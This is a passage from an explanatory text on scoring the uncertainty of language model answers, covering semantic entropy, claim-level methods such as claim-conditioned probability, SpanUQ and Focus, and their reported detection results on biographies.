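Reassigning probability from vague answers to more specific ones can also hide an error. Suppose nine samples are "Poland" and one is "Kraków", which is wrong. "Kraków" then receives all the probability, so the uncertainty score is zero even though that answer appeared only once. A system that happened to show that sample would present it with full confidence.

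The score helps little with questions that have several unrelated right answers. "The Seine", "the Loire" and "the Rhône" don't entail one another, so the entropy stays at 1.10 nats. If the inference model classifies the three answers as compatible, $D$ is zero and the score equals semantic entropy. Three contradictory answers would score twice as much, which helps to separate the two cases, but the valid answers still score as uncertain. Dong and colleagues explicitly exclude uncertainty that comes from ambiguous questions.

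The score also does not detect errors that a model makes consistently. The formula multiplies by $1+D$ instead of adding $D$ to keep the score at zero when a model has only one answer, so the score is zero even if that answer is wrong.

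## Scoring parts of a long answer

One score for a whole answer is enough when the answer is a name or a date. But a biography contains many separate claims, and a single score doesn't show which of them to check. In a test by Vashurin and colleagues, Mistral 7B made about 25 claims per biography, of which about five were false.

Long answers also make right-or-wrong grading uninformative. If a biography made 25 claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, fewer than one in 200 such biographies would be entirely right. Nearly every answer would count as wrong, leaving almost no right answers to compare them with when calculating an AUROC.

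*SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." Only the year is wrong, since she won the physics prize in 1903. An uncertainty score of 0.52 for the whole sentence doesn't show which part is wrong. Separate scores of 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901" show that the year is the most uncertain part.

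### Why sampled paragraphs rarely share a cluster

Two accurate biographies fail semantic entropy's two-way entailment test as soon as each includes a fact that the other leaves out.

Suppose a model knows ten minor facts about someone and includes each one in half of the biographies it writes. Two biographies include the same facts with probability 1 in 1,024, so ten samples form ten separate clusters about 96% of the time. The discrete semantic entropy is then at its maximum, even though the biographies never contradict one another. It would be just as high if the model invented different facts each time.

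Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence from the text before it and comparing the results. This doesn't work well either, because one new sentence may describe the person's family and another their profession. This difference reflects uncertainty about which fact to state next, even though the model's confidence in both facts may be high.

### Turning claims into questions

Their solution is to ask a question that fixes the topic, so that the sampled answers can be compared:

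1. A program splits the biography into factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times.
4. The program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, then computes their discrete semantic entropy.
5. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

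Suppose a biography claims that an engineer was born in Leeds, and the three new answers to "Where was she born?" are Leeds, Leeds and York. Together with the original claim, these answers form clusters of three and one, which have an entropy of 0.56 nats. Four texts can give only five entropy values: 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39. Averaging over several questions gives a finer scale and reduces the effect of a badly chosen question. For example, "What is she known for?" may have several right answers, which would raise the entropy of a true claim.

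Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. The texts averaged 442 characters and contained 150 claims in total, which the researchers labelled true or false by hand. They compared discrete semantic entropy with two methods that question the model directly. One asked whether the claim was likely to be true, and the other adapted P(True) to paragraphs.

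Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy had a much higher AUROC than both. It also gave the highest accuracy on the remaining claims until the most uncertain 20% had been dropped, after which P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy.

The test is small, however. If 50 of the 150 claims were false, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.045, and claims from the same biography may share errors. The test supports sampling and grouping over asking the model whether it is right. It does not show whether token probabilities would have done better, because GPT-4's probabilities were unavailable and no score based on them was included.

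### Claim-conditioned probability

Token-probability scores are easier to apply to claims because every token already has a probability. But those probabilities also reflect the model's choice of what to write about next, the same problem that arises when regenerating sentences.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a model's choice of word:

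- **Which claim to make:** the model may be about to give a year of graduation or a field of study.
- **How to word it:** it may write "art" or "painting".
- **What to claim:** it may name painting, acting or sculpture as the field of study.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to measure only a model's uncertainty about what to claim, because uncertainty about wording or about which kind of claim to make does not suggest a factual error. It replaces each word of a claim with the model's likely alternatives, and an inference model compares each altered text with the original. An alternative counts as another wording if the altered text entails the original, and as a rival claim if the altered text contradicts it. If the altered text does neither, CCP treats the alternative as the start of a different kind of claim and ignores it.

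Let $E_i$ contain the chosen word and the alternatives that keep its meaning, and let $D_i$ contain the alternatives that contradict it. The score for a word, and the uncertainty of a claim $C$, are

$$\mathrm{CCP}(s_i)=\frac{\sum_{v\in E_i}p(v\mid s_{<i},x)}{\sum_{v\in E_i\cup D_i}p(v\mid s_{<i},x)},\qquad U(C)=1-\prod_{i\in C}\mathrm{CCP}(s_i)$$

The method uses up to ten alternatives at each position and assembles whole words from tokens with beam search. Function words such as "the" and "in" always score 1, so they add no uncertainty.

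Take the sentence "She studied painting in Vienna", with invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Same meaning | Contradicting | Ignored | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| studied | 0.30 | "learned" 0.10 | "taught" 0.02 | "was" 0.40 | 0.40/0.42 = 0.95 |
| painting | 0.40 | "art" 0.15 | "sculpture" 0.05 | "at" 0.30 | 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 |
| Vienna | 0.45 | None | "Munich" 0.30, "Paris" 0.15 | "the" 0.05 | 0.45/0.90 = 0.50 |

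The sentence claims that she studied painting and that she studied in Vienna. If we count only the words in the table, these two claims have sequence probabilities of 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135, so the claim about painting looks slightly less certain. CCP, however, gives the painting claim an uncertainty of 0.13 and the Vienna claim 0.52, because most of the doubt about "painting" was about whether to name a subject at all, while the doubt about "Vienna" was about which city to name.

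The result depends heavily on the inference model. Someone can study in both Vienna and Munich, so a strict reader might say the two sentences don't contradict each other. If the inference model also treated Munich and Paris as compatible with Vienna, the method would ignore both and give "Vienna" a score of 1, which would reflect none of the doubt about the city.

The amount of text given to the inference model also matters. Fadeeva and colleagues compare only the words that belong to the claim, up to the word being tested. On biographies by Vicuna 13B, this gave an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for no context and 0.59 for the whole sentence up to that word. With the whole sentence, the inference model gave more weight to the shared context than to the replaced word, and classified too many alternatives as equivalent.

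### How well it detected false claims

Fadeeva and colleagues generated biographies of 100 famous people and had GPT-4 split them into claims. They labeled the English claims with FActScore, a program that checks claims against Wikipedia. CCP had the highest AUROC with all four English-language models, at 0.66 on Mistral 7B, 0.66 on Vicuna 13B, 0.71 on Jais 13B and 0.58 on GPT-3.5. Sequence probability had 0.59, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.54, respectively. The smaller lead on GPT-3.5 may be due to OpenAI's interface, which returned only five alternatives per position. In a separate test on Vicuna 13B, cutting the number of alternatives from ten to five lowered the AUROC by 0.02.

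FActScore's labels were right 77.2% of the time on 100 claims that people also checked. Measured against the human labels, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FActScore and 0.67 for sequence probability. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can be a strong alternative to fact-checking against an outside source. But only about 30 of the 100 claims were false, so chance could explain CCP's lead of 0.06 over FActScore.

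Vashurin and colleagues repeated the test in LM-Polygraph with better labels. GPT-4 judged the claims, and its verdicts matched human ones on 98% of a sample in English and 89% in the other languages. These are the AUROCs:

| Language and model | False claims | Sequence probability | P(True) | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 20.5% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| English, Jais 13B | 16.7% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
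| Arabic, Jais 13B | 17.4% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 58.6% | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 20.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

CCP came first everywhere except in Chinese, where P(True) matched it. Its lead over sequence probability ranged from 0.03 to 0.13, so accounting for meaning helped even though CCP generates no extra answers. In the same benchmark, sequence probability was hard to beat on whole answers when they were short. A claim can be as short as a trivia answer, but it is part of a longer text, where the model also has to choose what to say next.

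Most of the biographies' claims were true, so even an AUROC of 0.74 leaves many false alarms. Several people worked on both the method and the benchmark, so results from other groups are especially useful.

### Can sampling work on claims?

LM-Polygraph did not test any sampling methods on claims. Vashurin and colleagues explain that these methods can't work at the claim level because the sampled texts may diverge too much and leave out some claims.

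This is true of the usual methods applied unchanged to whole paragraphs, as the ten-fact example showed, but not of sampling in general. Farquhar and colleagues sample answers to a question about the claim, so every sample is on the right topic. Their procedure requires questions that fit the claim and more calls to the model, but neither is an obstacle in principle.

Whole-text samples can also be used if the program ignores those that don't mention the claim. Zhang and colleagues did this to label their training data. For each prompt, they generated one main answer and 20 samples, and a language model split the main answer into claims. For every claim, it then judged whether each sample supported it, contradicted it or didn't mention it. If $n_{\text{sup}}$ samples support the claim and $n_{\text{con}}$ contradict it, the uncertainty is

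$$u=\frac{n_{\text{con}}}{n_{\text{sup}}+n_{\text{con}}}$$

If 12 samples support a claim, four contradict it and four don't mention it, the result is 4/16, or 0.25, the share of contradictions among the samples that mention the claim. The method gives no score to a claim that no sample mentions, so the objection about missing claims still applies to those claims.

Five people checked 2,000 of the scored claims and found 18.6% of them wrong. The error rate rose with disagreement among the samples, from 5.8% among claims with the lowest contradiction rates to 87.6% among those with the highest. Treating a claim as wrong when its contradiction rate was at least 0.5 matched the human verdicts 89.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for treating every claim as right.

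Like other measures of agreement, the contradiction rate misses errors that appear in every sample. It can also be high for correct claims, which made up 22.3% of the claims with high rates. Zhang and colleagues reviewed those cases and attributed about 89% to real disagreement among the samples and the rest to faults in the labelling.

### SpanUQ: predicting disagreement for each claim

Generating and checking 20 samples for every answer would be too slow for most uses. So SpanUQ trains a small network (about 25 million parameters) to predict the contradiction rates from the hidden states of a single answer, much as semantic entropy probes predict semantic entropy. The network also finds the claims, and outputs them as a list of spans (stretches of text that each convey one piece of information) with an uncertainty for each. Spans can overlap, because one word may belong to several claims.

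Zhang and colleagues counted a span as an error if its contradiction rate was 0.5 or more. On Qwen3-14B, SpanUQ had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.808 for SelfCheckGPT, which measures agreement among ten sampled answers, and 0.603 for the average token entropy in a span. But these figures measure how well each method predicts disagreement among samples, which SpanUQ was trained to do, so an error repeated in every sample counts as a right answer.

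The human verdicts give a fairer test:

| Score | Errors left after dropping the most uncertain 20% | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 10.5% | 0.587 |
| Simpler probe, given the correct spans | 12.8% | 0.470 |
| Token entropy | 15.2% | 0.254 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 16.1% | 0.184 |
| P(True) | 16.8% | 0.140 |

The PRRs are slightly too low, because the calculation seems to assume that a perfect ordering would leave no errors at any level of rejection. But when the system keeps every span, 18.6% of them are wrong however they are ordered. Using the best achievable curve instead would raise every PRR by about a tenth without changing their ranking.

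SelfCheckGPT's poor result doesn't mean that sampling works worse than token entropy. Zhang and colleagues used SelfCheckGPT to compute one score per answer and copied that score to every span, so it couldn't rank two claims in the same text. The natural sampling baseline would have been the contradiction rate computed for each claim from the 20 samples. Claim-conditioned probability, the strongest token-based score in LM-Polygraph, is also missing from the comparison. The results do show that a probe trained on disagreement predicts human verdicts much better than raw token entropy does, and that learning which stretches of text to score helps.

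Scores for the parts can also be combined into a score for the whole answer, though a whole-answer score can't be split into claim scores in the same way. A weighted average of SpanUQ's span scores had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the uncertainty of the whole answer.

### HalluEntity: locating the wrong words

A claim can still contain several words that might be wrong. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset with a label for each small unit of text. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is right and the place is wrong.

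The dataset covers 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, containing 18,785 "entities", of which 15% are wrong. The term is broader than usual here and includes neutral words such as "he" and "on", which count as right. GPT-4o marked the entities using existing labels for short factual statements, and the researchers checked and corrected its work.

Yeh and colleagues computed scores with 17 other models, since they needed token probabilities. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with precision (the share of flagged units that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong units that are flagged) at each score's best threshold:

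| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Focus scores a token by adding its negative log-probability to a measure based on its entropy. It scores only keywords, corrects the probabilities for how common each word is, and passes uncertainty from earlier words to later ones that depend on them.

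The keyword filter may account for much of Focus's lead. Suppose that half of the correct units are filler words, which the filter scores as zero, and that a method ranks everything else at random. Every wrong unit then ranks above the filler and has an even chance of ranking above each of the other correct units, so the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This is close to what Focus achieved, but the method could not tell a true name from a false one. Yeh and colleagues found that Focus often flags names whether or not they are right.

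Even Focus would be tiring to use. A typical biography in the dataset has 120 units, about 18 of them wrong. At its best threshold, Focus would flag about 31 units, so a reader would check 19 correct ones to find 12 errors and would still miss the other six.

The location of the errors helps explain why plain token probabilities did so poorly. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were part of an error, compared with 25% in the middle and 36% of the last six words. But the models were least confident at the start of a sentence, where there is the most freedom over what to say, and became more confident towards the end. SAR's deletion test can give too little weight to a name. For example, removing either word of "Santa Cruz" barely changes the meaning of a sentence that already mentions the city.

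CCP's AUROC of 0.57 seems to conflict with the 0.74 it reached on Mistral 7B's biographies, but the two tests differ in ways that probably lowered CCP's score here. In the version Yeh and colleagues describe, the inference model receives the preceding context instead of only the claim's own words, and Fadeeva and colleagues found that too much context lowered the AUROC by 0.07. The models were also scoring text that ChatGPT had written. Vashurin and colleagues argue that this biases the results, because a model may assign very different probabilities to text it didn't write than to its own. A low probability can then mean only that the scoring model would have chosen another phrase.

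A larger scoring model rarely helped, and most gains were below 0.01. This is less surprising if the scoring model's probabilities measure how unusual ChatGPT's wording is. The results are therefore good evidence against using another model's raw token probabilities to find errors, but weaker evidence about how well a model's own probabilities would work.

Yeh and colleagues excluded semantic entropy because it doesn't score individual tokens. The question-based procedure could still score a date or a place, using separate questions such as "When was he born?" and "Where was he born?" It would be less suitable for the neutral words that make up much of the dataset.

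### Choosing a score for claims

None of these tests compared a claim's token probabilities with the agreement of several answers about the same claim:

| Test | Unit | Token-based scores | Scores from sampled answers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Claim | None | Semantic entropy for each claim | Semantic entropy |
| Fadeeva and colleagues; LM-Polygraph | Claim | Sequence probability, entropy, CCP and others | None | CCP |
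| Zhang and colleagues | Span | Token entropy | One score per answer, copied to each span | SpanUQ, a trained probe |
| Yeh and colleagues | Entity | Token probability, entropy, CCP, SAR, Focus | None | Focus |

In the tests that included token probabilities, the best score always did more than combine them. CCP compares the meanings of alternative words, SpanUQ learns from disagreement among samples, and Focus uses the type of word and its links to earlier text. The case for using raw probabilities alone is weak for parts of a long answer, though not for short factual answers.

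The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. For a biography with 25 claims, the question-based procedure has to generate at least 25 questions and 75 answers, three per question. CCP increased the running time for 100 biographies by 8%, or by 3% with a smaller inference model that worked just as well. Those figures leave out the time to split the text into claims, a step the question-based procedure also requires. SpanUQ adds less than 3% and finds the claims itself, but labelling its training data took about 350,000 sampled answers, and each new model needs its own trained network.

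A developer's access to the model may limit the choice of method before cost becomes a consideration. SpanUQ requires hidden states, and CCP requires the probabilities of several alternative tokens at each position. A developer whose provider returns only text can still use the question-based procedure.
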